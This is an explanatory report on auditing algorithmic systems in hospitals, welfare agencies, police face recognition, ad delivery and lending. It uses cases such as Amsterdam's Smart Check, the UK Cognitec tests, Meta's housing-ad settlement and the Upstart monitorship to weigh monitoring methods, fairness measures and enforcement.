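|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a multi-hospital system | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Critical access (very small and remote) | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Government-owned | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| For-profit | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Testing became more common overall. In 2023, 63% of users had tested all or most models for accuracy and 44% had tested them for bias. Accuracy testing did not increase at independent hospitals, where the rate was 44% in 2023 and 41% in 2024.

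These figures probably make hospitals look more careful than they are. Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, and they described their own work without having to show results. The survey also counted tests on data from the wider health system, so a hospital could answer yes because another hospital in its chain had tested the model. A test at another hospital may not be good enough, given how much the right cut-off varied for Epic's model. And 18% of respondents didn't know whether their hospital monitored its models after launch, although the survey went to the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology.

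Taylor (2026), in *AI use is growing in healthcare*, reports on an Oklahoma researcher who found that rural hospitals were slow to adopt AI and argues for investment in those that can't afford to evaluate it safely. Even with more funding, small hospitals would have too few patients to evaluate AI quickly. A hospital with two sepsis cases a month would need more than two years to collect the 52 cases in the CUSUM example. Small hospitals could pool their results, as long as someone also checks whether any one of them differs from the rest.

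### How often to audit

For the hospital with 20 sepsis cases a month, a fall in sensitivity from 60% to 45% means three more missed cases every month. The number of patients affected therefore depends on how quickly the decline is detected.

| Approach | Time to detect the decline | Extra missed cases by then | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit | 6 months on average, up to 12 | 18 on average, up to 36 | One fee a year |
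| Audit after each known change | Possibly before launch, but never if nobody notices the change | From none to unlimited | Testing for each update |
| Continuous monitoring (CUSUM) | About 2.5 months on average | About 8 | Staff time all year |

The estimate for the yearly audit is generous because it assumes the auditor recognises the decline immediately. An auditor who calculated a single average for the whole year would mix good months with bad ones and might miss the decline.

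Continuous monitoring takes more work than it may seem, because someone has to establish which patients really had sepsis. If a clinician spends half an hour on each of 20 cases a month, that is 120 hours a year for one tool, and a large hospital may have dozens. Automated definitions of sepsis require much less work, but Wong and colleagues warn that they don't always match the judgment of doctors who review the records. A hospital could use an automated definition every month and have a clinician check a random sample.

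Audits after known changes are the most efficient way to check updates, because the hospital can test the new version before it affects anyone. They don't detect gradual changes in the patient population or a language model that another company replaces without notice. Continuous monitoring covers those cases and is most useful for tools that influence urgent treatment. For a tool that predicts missed appointments, checking a few automatic measures each month and auditing once a year would probably be enough.

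A hospital that monitors its own tools still needs an occasional independent audit. Its managers may have chosen the tool and may not want to learn that it has failed, so they have a reason to set lenient limits or explain away an alarm. An auditor should check a sample of cases, ask why the hospital chose its limits, and find out what staff did each time the tool crossed one, but doesn't need to repeat the monitoring each year.

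## Audits of welfare and police systems

Welfare claimants who distrust a government's software can't apply to a different government, whereas patients may be able to change hospitals. If a government system makes a mistake, people can lose their income or their liberty. Public bodies are, however, audited by national audit offices, which rarely audit private companies. A national audit office usually has a legal right to inspect government records, doesn't depend on fees from the agencies it audits, and reports to parliament. Its main weakness is that it can normally only recommend changes.

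### The childcare scandal and the Dutch auditors

In 2019 it emerged that the Dutch tax authority had used a self-learning algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Its risk profiles included dual nationality and low income as warning signs. Politico's *Dutch scandal serves as a warning for Europe* (2022) reports that officials penalised families on mere suspicion. Over six years, the authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Many families fell into debt, and the government resigned in 2021. A more accurate algorithm would have reduced the number of victims, but officials would still have harmed innocent people by treating risk scores as proof.

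The Netherlands Court of Audit had begun to examine government algorithms more generally. In *Understanding algorithms* (2021), it concluded that agencies designed algorithms around the government's interests, not those of citizens. The government had no list of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one. It includes requirements on who is responsible for an algorithm, whether anyone checks it for bias, and who can access the system.

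The Netherlands Court of Audit then applied these requirements to nine algorithms in use. It chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or a high risk of misuse, and took them from different parts of government. *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022) reports that three passed and six failed.

| Result | What the algorithms do | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | Assess fitness to drive; match traffic fines to number plates; check benefit payments | None against the basic requirements |
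| Failed on several counts | Predict where and when crime is likely | Police did not check for bias |
| Failed on several counts | Judge the quality of passport photos; check whether foreigners have already registered | Agencies had outsourced the work without agreeing who was responsible for what |
| Failed on IT controls | Help to award housing benefit, state pensions and Covid support for businesses | Weak protection against unauthorised access |

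The auditors deliberately picked risky systems, so the results don't mean that two-thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. The auditors showed that the agencies were badly placed to notice if the six algorithms had treated anyone unfairly, but did not show that they had. The passport office, for example, could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photos correctly.

The minister responsible for digitisation promised to act, but the police and the migration service were less willing. In their press release, *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), the auditors called the two agencies' response "particularly worrying". They also warned against simply switching algorithms off. One agency had stopped using a tool that checked applications for personal budgets, which left staff with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

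In October 2024, Dutch auditors reported that central government agencies were using or had tested 433 AI systems and had not properly assessed the risks of about half, according to Dutch News' *Government use of AI unregulated and open to risk* (2024). Only 5% of the systems were in the public register of algorithms.

### Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare model

Dutch cities also use algorithms to look for welfare fraud. According to Compact, Rotterdam's local audit office warned in 2021 that the city's risk scores might depend on gender and neighbourhood. Rotterdam later told journalists that it had never tested for bias against vulnerable groups. Amsterdam wanted to improve on Rotterdam's approach.

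In Amsterdam a caseworker screens every welfare application and can refer suspicious ones to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to take over the first screening. Officials hoped it would reduce the number of investigations, increase the share that found errors, and save €2.4 million a year.

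The city took most of the precautions experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect, and gave it 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and previous benefits, but not their gender, nationality or age. Data protection bodies and the consultancy Deloitte approved the project.

Amsterdam also gave its code to journalists, who analysed the model in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city couldn't share individual records under privacy law, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them totals for each group. The journalists had to trust those totals, and the city couldn't exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

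Amsterdam defined fairness as wrongly flagging the same share of applicants in every group. The original model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch ones, so non-Dutch applicants were about 1.3 times as likely to face a needless investigation. But those are percentages of all applicants, including those who had made serious errors. Among applicants who hadn't, the model flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones, a ratio of 1.7. The city's measure therefore understated the gap among people who should not have been flagged. Dutch applicants did worse when measured by the share of flags that were wrong, which was 40% for them and 33% for non-Dutch applicants. Such measures often conflict when groups have different base rates.

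The city tested the model on past applications, with no consequences for the applicants, and then on new ones. It also tested its caseworkers for bias, which few organisations do.

| Who or what did the screening | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women |
| Original model, past applications | Non-Dutch applicants (by 30%) and men (by 14%); people with non-Western nationality almost twice as likely as Westerners |
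| Corrected model, past applications | Little difference by nationality, but a wider gap between full-time parents and others |
| Corrected model, live pilot in 2023 | Dutch nationals, women (by 22%) and people with children |

To correct the model, the city retrained it so that past cases in which non-Western applicants had made serious errors counted for less, and similar cases involving Western applicants counted for more. This seemed to work, and in internal tests the corrected model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

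The Smart Check pilot covered nearly 1,600 applications. The system sent more people to investigators than intended, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than the caseworkers' had been. The cut-off for flagging an application was probably too low. More than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but that wouldn't explain why the bias had changed direction.

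Chance may be part of the explanation. If the model wrongly flagged 110 of 800 women and 90 of 800 men, women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the difference would not be statistically significant. A longer pilot could have settled this, but it would have meant investigating more people needlessly.

The project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. Groot Wassink later said he would have struggled to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had cost roughly €535,000.

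Supporters point out that the city went back to caseworkers even though its own tests had found them biased too. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, calls the outcome "a bit like no decision". Amsterdam has postponed its promised report on human bias in the welfare process several times, which strengthens his point.

In March 2022, long before the pilot, a council of benefit recipients and advocates told Amsterdam that the experiment was disproportionate, because only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no technical correction could fix a bad idea. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

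The auditing of Smart Check succeeded because the pilot revealed problems that the earlier tests had missed, and the city acted on them within months. But auditors can't answer de Zwart's question by comparing a model with its targets.

### Testing police face recognition

British police compare pictures of unknown people, for instance from CCTV, with photos of people they have previously detained. They run about 25,000 of these searches a month on a national database of about 19 million images, according to the *Summary* (2025) from the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The ministry commissioned the National Physical Laboratory, the country's measurement institute, to test the algorithm, which comes from the company Cognitec.

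The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) describes a test using photos of 401 volunteers, who were actors, extras and police cadets. The researchers searched for these faces among about 180,000 custody images, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another photo of the volunteer. In the other 3,914 it didn't, so any match was false. The algorithm scores how similar two faces are, and the police can set it to return only matches above a threshold.

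| Threshold | Correct person found | False matches: all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.8, 9.9% of searches for Black women produced a false match, almost 100 times the rate for white women (0.1%). The figure for Black women is based on only 60 people, and its margin of error runs from about 5% to 15%, but even 5% would be far above the rate for white women.

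These errors affect whoever the algorithm wrongly returns, rather than the person in the search photo, who isn't in the database. The person returned is usually of the same sex and ethnicity, and could become a suspect.

The percentages don't predict how often false matches happen in practice. The police database contains a different mix of people and is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives the algorithm many more chances to find a lookalike. The volunteers' photos were also clearer than much CCTV footage. The laboratory didn't test whether officers would have spotted the false matches.

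### How the police responded

Police chiefs knew about the bias more than a year before the public did. Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, describe documents showing that the chiefs received the laboratory's findings in September 2024. The chiefs raised the threshold, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the decision a month later because forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The higher threshold had cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%.

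At 25,000 searches a month, that is a fall from 14,000 to 3,500. The forces' complaint is understandable, but the fall doesn't show how many real suspects they lost. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 removed every false match and only about 7% of the correct ones. If the police made a similar change, either most of the lost leads were false or CCTV images score much lower than the volunteers' photos. Investigating a random sample of the lost leads would have shown which was true. When the results came out in December 2025, the Home Office and the police chiefs refused to say what threshold they were using.

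The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, had not heard about the bias either. Its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) called this disappointing, given the ICO's regular contact with the Home Office and the police. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police had version 5.5 of the software while Cognitec was selling version 5.9, which the company says is much less biased.

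The Home Office said that the bias arose only in "a limited set of circumstances" and that trained staff check every match. It bought a new algorithm, which it expected to introduce in 2026, and asked the police inspectorate to investigate.

The inspectors' findings, published in November 2026, undermine the assurance about human checks. Some investigators didn't know that a match is a lead rather than evidence, and some made too few further enquiries before acting on one. In a few cases, officers relied too heavily on the results. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports that the inspectors also found continuing bias in the algorithm and staff who searched with blurred pictures. Forces had reported no wrongful arrests from these searches by November 2025, but nobody knows how many people police have questioned by mistake.

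### What "equitable" means in the live tests

The laboratory has also tested live systems, which compare passers-by with a watchlist. Mansfield (2023), in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, had the volunteers walk past police cameras in London and Cardiff. He found NEC's system equitable at a threshold of 0.6 or above. At 0.56, it falsely matched 22 Black, eight Asian and three white volunteers.

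"Equitable" can mean that the researchers saw too few errors to detect a difference. At a match threshold of 0.6, NEC's system falsely matched seven people, none of them white, although white volunteers accounted for 45% of the walks. If every walk had carried the same risk of a false match, the chance that none of the seven would be white was about 1.5% (0.55⁷). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the results prompted the comparison and Mansfield's own tests found no significant difference. But the results are still a poor basis for telling the public that the system treats everyone equally.

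The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) has the same limitation. At a threshold of 55 (Corsight uses a different scale), three people triggered false alerts, again none of them white, and the researchers judged the system equitable. At 50, with a watchlist of 18,000, they judged it not equitable. All these tests use the same 401 volunteers from 2022. Using the same group makes products easier to compare, but a larger group would make the verdicts more reliable.

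### Finding the systems to audit

An audit office can only examine systems it knows about. New York City requires its agencies to list each year the tools that use AI or similar methods to help make decisions that materially affect the public. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) reports that 19 of 58 agencies listed a total of 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before.

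Some entries would give an auditor a good start. The child welfare agency describes a model that ranks about 50,000 investigations a year by the risk of severe harm to a child, so that reviewers can check the top 3,000 or so. The agency also says it retrained the model because of drift. But 39 agencies, including the probation department and the housing authority, listed nothing. Readers can't tell whether these agencies have no such tools or interpreted the definition narrowly.

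The New York State Comptroller, whose office criticised New York City's AI governance in 2023, found in a follow-up report this August that the city had only partly carried out each of his three recommendations. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* quotes him saying that the city "still does not maintain a complete inventory". The city relies on agencies to report their own tools, and some risk assessments are voluntary. Smart Cities Dive, a trade publication, adds that the city hasn't finished setting requirements for approving tools or monitoring them for accuracy and bias. The city replied that its latest list was the longest yet. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which will assess agencies' tools and handle complaints, was due by June but had not publicly announced anything about its work by the time of the audit.

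Zou (2026), in *New York Is Struggling to Track Its Own AI Use*, reports that only 13 of roughly 100 state agencies listed any programs in New York State's inventory, for a total of 19 AI programs. The list includes Google Translate but not the face recognition that the motor vehicles department has used since 2010. It also has no entries from the State Police, although contract records show that they use an AI tool to monitor threats. Agencies can ask to keep a tool off the public list for safety or privacy reasons, and the state hasn't revealed how many did.

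Auditors could also use Zou's method. Suppose an auditor searches contracts and finds 20 AI systems, of which only five are among the 19 in the inventory. This suggests that the inventory contains about a quarter of all systems, so the true total is around 76 (19 × 20/5). The estimate is rough because it assumes that systems in the contracts are as likely to be in the inventory as any others, but it would help the auditor judge whether the inventory was missing a few systems or many.

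Even a complete list may not show which systems anyone has checked. In the Australian state of New South Wales, all ten agencies auditors examined keep an AI register, but only four record the AI they have formally assessed, according to IDM's *NSW Agencies Cannot Say What AI They Run*.

### Auditing the purpose

A government that intrudes on people's privacy generally needs a legal basis, and the intrusion has to be proportionate to its purpose. Accuracy tests provide only part of the evidence for proportionality. If 3% of applications are fraudulent, about 48 of the 1,600 in Amsterdam's pilot were, and the city scored all 1,600 to find them. Defenders of the pilot can reply that the model also looked for honest mistakes and that caseworkers already screened every application. An auditor can report how many people face a needless investigation for each serious error found, but the acceptable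 number is a political choice.

An accurate algorithm can make an unlawful practice more effective. The British inspectors found that police had kept custody images they should have deleted. If an algorithm correctly matches a suspect to one of those images, the match counts as a success in an accuracy test, although the police had no right to search it. An auditor who examined only the algorithm would not discover that the police should have deleted the image.

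Auditors can check whether someone with the authority to approve a system's purpose did so, on what legal basis, and after considering which alternatives. They don't have to decide for themselves whether the purpose is justified. Amsterdam would have done poorly on authorization, because members of its elected council learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start, after officials had worked on it for years. One member, Elisabeth IJmker, felt that the city was informing the council rather than asking it to decide.

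British police added face recognition to the national database in 2013. In November 2026 the government announced laws to govern the technology and an independent watchdog to oversee it (Home Office, *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology*, 2026).

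## From audit finding to correction

Amsterdam dropped its welfare model within months of a disappointing pilot. British police chiefs raised the threshold for face recognition searches in response to a bad test result, but lowered it again when forces complained. Both were free to decide how to respond to the finding. A company has the same freedom unless it could lose customers over bad publicity, a court has ordered it to meet a target, or someone could sue it and win.

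### Naming companies in public

The best-known case of publicity leading to correction is Gender Shades, which Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published in February 2018. They tested software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph, using pictures of 1,270 parliamentarians from African and European countries. The products came from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which sells Face++. All three products made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women.

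*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos, two companies not named in the first audit.

| Product | Named in the first audit? | Error for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error for darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error for everyone, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face++ | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
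| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

The three companies named in the audit all released better versions of their systems within about seven months. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, had error rates in 2018 close to those the named companies had a year earlier.

This suggests, but doesn't prove, that publicity caused the improvement. Nobody tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may also have improved, from a worse start. The named companies may already have been working on new versions. They also received their results before publication, so a private warning might have been enough. Because the follow-up used the same photographs, it can't show how much the products improved on other faces.

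Publicity was also unusually likely to lead to a correction in this case because the audit ranked rival products on one simple measure, business customers could switch to a competitor, and the companies could fix the fault without giving up revenue. Job applicants can't switch to another hiring tool, and the employer, who can, may never hear about the problem. In New York City, few employers publish audits, and the city has rarely checked them.

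Most audits have less effect than Gender Shades did. Birhane and colleagues found that only some audits led to accountability, and they link success to an audit's design and institutional setting as well as its methods. An academic who publishes an accurate measurement and does nothing further gives nobody a reason to act on it. Failed audits are hard to count, though, because a company may quietly fix a fault without crediting the audit that found it.

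### A court-approved target for Meta

Binding targets leave a company less choice. The fullest example is a US case about housing adverts on Facebook and Instagram. The US housing department filed a complaint against Facebook, now Meta, in August 2018, and the Justice Department took the case to court in June 2022. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, it was the government's first case about algorithmic bias under the Fair Housing Act, which bans discrimination in housing.

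The government objected to the tools that let advertisers choose an audience and to what Meta's software did afterwards. Each time Meta can show someone an advert, it holds an automatic auction. It multiplies each advertiser's bid by the predicted chance that the person will respond, then adds a score for the advert's quality. If the software predicts that women will click on an advert for a flat more often than men, the advert wins more auctions to reach women, even if the landlord wanted to reach both equally.

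Meta settled on the day the government sued. In the Justice Department's *Settlement Agreement* (2022), the company denied wrongdoing but agreed to stop using one of its targeting tools for housing adverts and to build a system to deliver them more evenly. It also paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum available but trivial for a company of Meta's size. The court would supervise the agreement for four years.

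The new software, called the Variance Reduction System, compares two audiences. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's chosen criteria and has recently seen any advert on Meta's platforms. The actual audience is those who see this particular advert. If men account for 50% of the eligible audience's advert views but only 40% of the views of this advert, the variance is

½ × (|50% − 40%| + |50% − 60%|) = 10%

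Meta would have to move a tenth of the views from women to men to match the eligible audience. The system measures this gap repeatedly while an advert runs, and raises or lowers the bids to narrow it. It does the same for race, which Meta doesn't record and so estimates from surnames and postcodes.

### The targets and the checks

Meta and the Justice Department agreed on what share of housing adverts had to stay within a variance of 10%, and what share within 5%. The targets rose at the end of 2023. An outside firm, Guidehouse, checked Meta's results every four months. The table combines figures from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* reports (2023 and 2024) for adverts that Meta showed more than 1,000 times.

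| Share of adverts within the limit | First target | Result, January–April 2023 | Later target | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 89.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 73.2% | 81.6% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Race, 10% or less | 72.2% | 77.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Race, 5% or less | 54.3% | 56.7% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta beat every target in both periods, including the separate targets for adverts with at least 300 views. Its results also improved as the targets rose, and most audits lack evidence of this kind of improvement.

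Guidehouse recalculated Meta's figures and got exactly the same answers, but it worked from totals that Meta supplied for each advert. The match therefore shows that Meta did the arithmetic correctly, but it is much weaker evidence that the totals were right. Meta also proposed Guidehouse for the job and paid its fees, although the Justice Department had to approve the choice and a judge could settle disputes about access to information.

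Guidehouse did test part of the process with invented users and adverts. Meta adds random noise to its estimates of race to protect people's privacy, and Guidehouse wanted to know whether this made the results look better. Meta processed the invented data 30 times with noise, and Guidehouse processed it without. On average, 32.9% of adverts had a variance of 5% or less with the noise and 54.2% without it, so the noise made Meta look worse in this test. The noise also made individual results unreliable. One advert's variance ranged from 2.9% to 26.3%, although its data never changed.

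The consequences of missing a target were mild at first. Meta had to explain why it had missed and how it would meet the target next time. After two misses in a row, covering eight months, the government could start a dispute procedure, which required at least 60 days of talks before the dispute went to the judge.

### An outside test of the system

In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested what Guidehouse couldn't. They bought pairs of identical adverts and labelled one in each pair as housing, which switches the system on. The adverts were for other things, such as a hair product, golf and university courses, because Meta may reject a housing advert that lacks the label. Each advert ran for a day on a budget of $20, and each pair used two similar audiences drawn from North Carolina's voter records. They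 ran 36 pairs, half to measure differences by race and half to measure differences by sex.

The system did what the settlement required. It reduced the variance by race from above 10% to below 10% in all 18 pairs, and to below 5% in 15 of them. Variance by sex was mostly low already.

That finding is partly circular. The researchers couldn't see Meta's data on the eligible audience, so they estimated the right balance by averaging the adverts that ran with the system on, which assumes that the system works. The hair advert gives clearer evidence. In all three repetitions, Black users received 60–65% of its views without the system and 43–44% with it.

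The effects on reach and price don't depend on that estimate. With the system on, an advert reached 9.8% fewer people on average for the same budget, and reaching 1,000 people cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons for the hair advert, both groups saw it less. The tests were small, and the housing label might have affected delivery in other ways, but the pattern suggests that Meta made delivery fairer in a way that left advertisers paying more per person reached and users seeing some adverts less.

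The same researchers found that Meta's system had less effect where Meta had adopted it voluntarily than where it was legally required. In October 2023 Meta extended the system to job and credit adverts in the US (Austin, 2023, *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts*), although no binding target applied to them. When the researchers labelled the hair advert as a job or credit advert, Black users received 55–60% of its views, much closer to the result without the system. This comes from one advert and three audiences, so it isn't conclusive, but it is a fairly direct comparison of the same company's technology with and without a legal target.

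### What the targets left out

Meta could have met the targets without giving anyone more access to housing adverts. Imana and colleagues identify three gaps in the terms.

The targets count every view of an advert, including repeat views by the same person. If 100 men each see an advert for a flat once and one woman sees it 100 times, the variance is zero, even though 100 times as many men as women have seen it.

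The targets also count adverts equally, whatever their size. Meta could miss the 10% limit on race for 19% of the larger adverts and still comply. The researchers found that among about 33,000 political adverts, for which Meta publishes figures, the biggest 19% received 79% of all views. If housing adverts follow a similar pattern, Meta could have applied the system only to small advertisers without affecting most views. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but readers could not tell from Guidehouse's published percentages if it had.

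Finally, the targets don't prevent levelling down. Suppose an advert reaches 600 women and 400 men. Meta could make the numbers equal by showing it to 200 fewer women, which wouldn't help any men.

These faults are all fairly easy to fix. The researchers propose measuring the number of people reached, setting separate targets for large and small adverts, and forbidding the system to reduce the total number of views. *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), a guide by the advocacy group Upturn for lawyers and regulators, also recommends covering characteristics such as disability and national origin, and showing advertisers what compliance costs them.

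Imana and colleagues also tried a simpler method. They split a $20 budget into four $5 campaigns, one each for Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and compared these with a single $20 campaign using Meta's system. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, the four campaigns reached more people in every group, at a lower cost per person. Advertisers can also understand this method, whereas Meta tells them nothing about how its system changes their bids.

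The method isn't ready to replace Meta's. Equal budgets don't guarantee equal views, and the number of campaigns grows quickly as more characteristics are added. Most advertisers don't know their audience's race, so Meta would have to divide the budget for them. It would then sort users by estimated race before deciding which campaign could reach them, which might raise new legal objections. But the experiment does show that an audience can be made fairer without making it smaller. A regulator could have learned this before agreeing to the targets if the settlement had required Meta to compare several methods.

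### When the oversight ran out

The court's supervision was due to end on 27 June 2026. As of November 2025, the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the court record showed no filing after January 2023, so neither side had by then asked to extend the agreement or end it early. Unless one of them did so later, the agreement expired as scheduled.

There seems to be no public account of what Meta did next. At one report every four months, Guidehouse would have written about ten over the life of the agreement. The Justice Department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five. Meta promised to post reports on its own page "on an ongoing basis", but last updated that page in December 2023.

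If the agreement did expire, housing adverts are now in the same position as job adverts were when the researchers tested them. Meta may still run the system, but it no longer has to meet the agreement's numerical targets. The Fair Housing Act still applies, and the government gave up only its existing claims, so it could sue over new discrimination. A lawsuit looks unlikely, since the same department argued in June 2026 that employers should not be liable for unequal results that they probably didn't intend.

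Meta's later settlement with a group of states over teenagers' use of social media has stronger oversight terms. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) reports that an independent auditor will have access to relevant data, systems, records and staff. The auditor will report to a committee of state attorneys general and publish summaries. Most of the obligations will last ten years. An auditor with that much access could have asked Meta which housing adverts missed the target and how many people those adverts reached.

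### Liability and the search for a fairer model

A company may correct a system without being ordered to because it fears a lawsuit. Under American discrimination law, a claim about unequal results typically has three steps. The person suing shows that a practice disadvantages a group. The company then shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would have met the same need.

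The last step matters most for software because a developer can train thousands of versions of a model and choose among them. Two versions may predict repayment about equally well but approve different numbers of Black applicants. Deciding what counts as "equally well" is difficult, and it was the central question in a dispute at the online lender Upstart.

In 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that Upstart would charge a graduate of Howard University, a historically Black institution, about $3,500 more for a $30,000 loan than an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart disputed the group's method but agreed with the group and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, to let the law firm Relman Colfax examine its lending model. The firm published four reports between 2021 and 2024.

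The monitor, Relman Colfax, found that Upstart approved Black applicants at a substantially lower rate than white applicants, and identified an alternative model that would narrow the gap. Upstart declined to adopt the alternative because it predicted repayment less accurately. The monitor thought the loss of accuracy was too small to rule out the alternative, given the uncertainty in the measurements. The final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), records that the two sides never resolved this disagreement.

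An invented example shows why more data wouldn't have settled the question. Suppose 10.0% of borrowers default under the current model and 10.4% under the alternative, each measured on 10,000 loans. The difference has a z-score of about 0.9, so it could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 loans each, the z-score would be about 3, and the lender could fairly say that the increase is real. But it would still be four extra defaults per 1,000 loans. Whether a lender must accept that increase to approve more Black applicants is a legal question, and American courts have not given a clear answer.

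The Upstart review went further than most audits, since the monitor, Relman Colfax, examined the model and proposed a specific correction. But the arrangement was voluntary, so Relman Colfax could only recommend the change. A judge could have ruled on it, and a settlement like Meta's could have set in advance how much accuracy the company had to give up.

### What the Workday case could change

The case against Workday shows how slow the courts can be. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, and in July 2024 the court held that Workday could be liable as an agent of the employers that use its software, if they had given it part of the job of rejecting applicants. The provider's liability matters for correction because the provider can change the product for every customer, while an employer can change only its own settings.

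Workday has asked the judge to break up the group of more than 15,000 applicants. People can sue together only if they have enough in common, so the request could succeed if the judge accepts that each employer configures the software differently. If it does, most applicants would have to sue alone, and few could afford the experts needed to examine a ranking model over one lost job. Nearly four years after Mobley sued, no court has decided whether the software discriminates.

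A lawsuit can force a company to disclose evidence that an outside auditor can only request. In the lawsuit against Workday, for example, the court can order the company to hand over logs and internal tests. The prospect of disclosing test results may also lead providers to fix their tools before any verdict, but it may instead lead them to avoid testing.

### When testing creates evidence

Suppose an employer's analyst finds that a ranking tool has an impact ratio of 0.7 for older applicants. If the employer keeps using the tool, it can't claim that it didn't know about the disparity. It also now has a document that a rejected applicant could use in court, which it wouldn't have if it had never run the analysis.

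A hypothetical example shows how strong this incentive can be. Suppose the employer thinks there is a 30% chance that its tool has an unlawful gap. If it never tests the tool, a gap carries a 5% chance of a $5 million loss in court, so the expected cost is 0.3 × 0.05 × $5 million, or $75,000. If it tests, it will spend $200,000 fixing any gap it finds, and the written result raises the chance of losing a case about past applicants to 15%. The expected cost is then 0.3 × ($200,000 + 0.15 × $5 million), or $285,000. This calculation excludes the future claims that the fix would prevent, which a manager worried about this year's budget may also ignore.

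Legal protection for self-testing is meant to encourage it by keeping the results out of court. American credit law has offered limited protection of this kind since 1996. A lender that tests its own compliance can withhold the results from regulators and people who sue it, provided it takes appropriate action to correct any likely violation. It loses the protection if it publishes the results or uses them in its own defence.

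The protection covers only tests that create new information, such as sending pairs of trained testers to apply for loans. It doesn't cover statistical analysis of the lender's existing applications. A lender that ran invented applications through its model might qualify, but one that calculated approval rates from its logs would not, although the logs are better evidence of how it treated real people.

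A similar rule for hiring tools would probably lead to more tests and franker reports. Analysts could write "the tool disadvantages older applicants" instead of calling the gap an observation. Some applicants would benefit from corrections that nobody would otherwise have made.

Protecting self-tests would mainly harm people the tool has already rejected, who would lose some of the best evidence for their claims. The public would also learn less. If Microsoft and IBM had discovered their own errors in a protected test, they might have fixed them, but nobody could have compared the two companies with Amazon. A company could also label every embarrassing analysis a self-test to get the protection.

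A narrower rule could avoid much of this. It could protect the company's analysis but not the underlying logs, so applicants could still hire an expert to repeat the calculation. The protection could expire if the company didn't correct the fault within, say, six months, and it could exclude audits that the law already requires. Making protection depend on a correction would be an improvement, because companies can often get some secrecy today by having their lawyers commission the test, and attorney-client privilege doesn't oblige them to fix anything.

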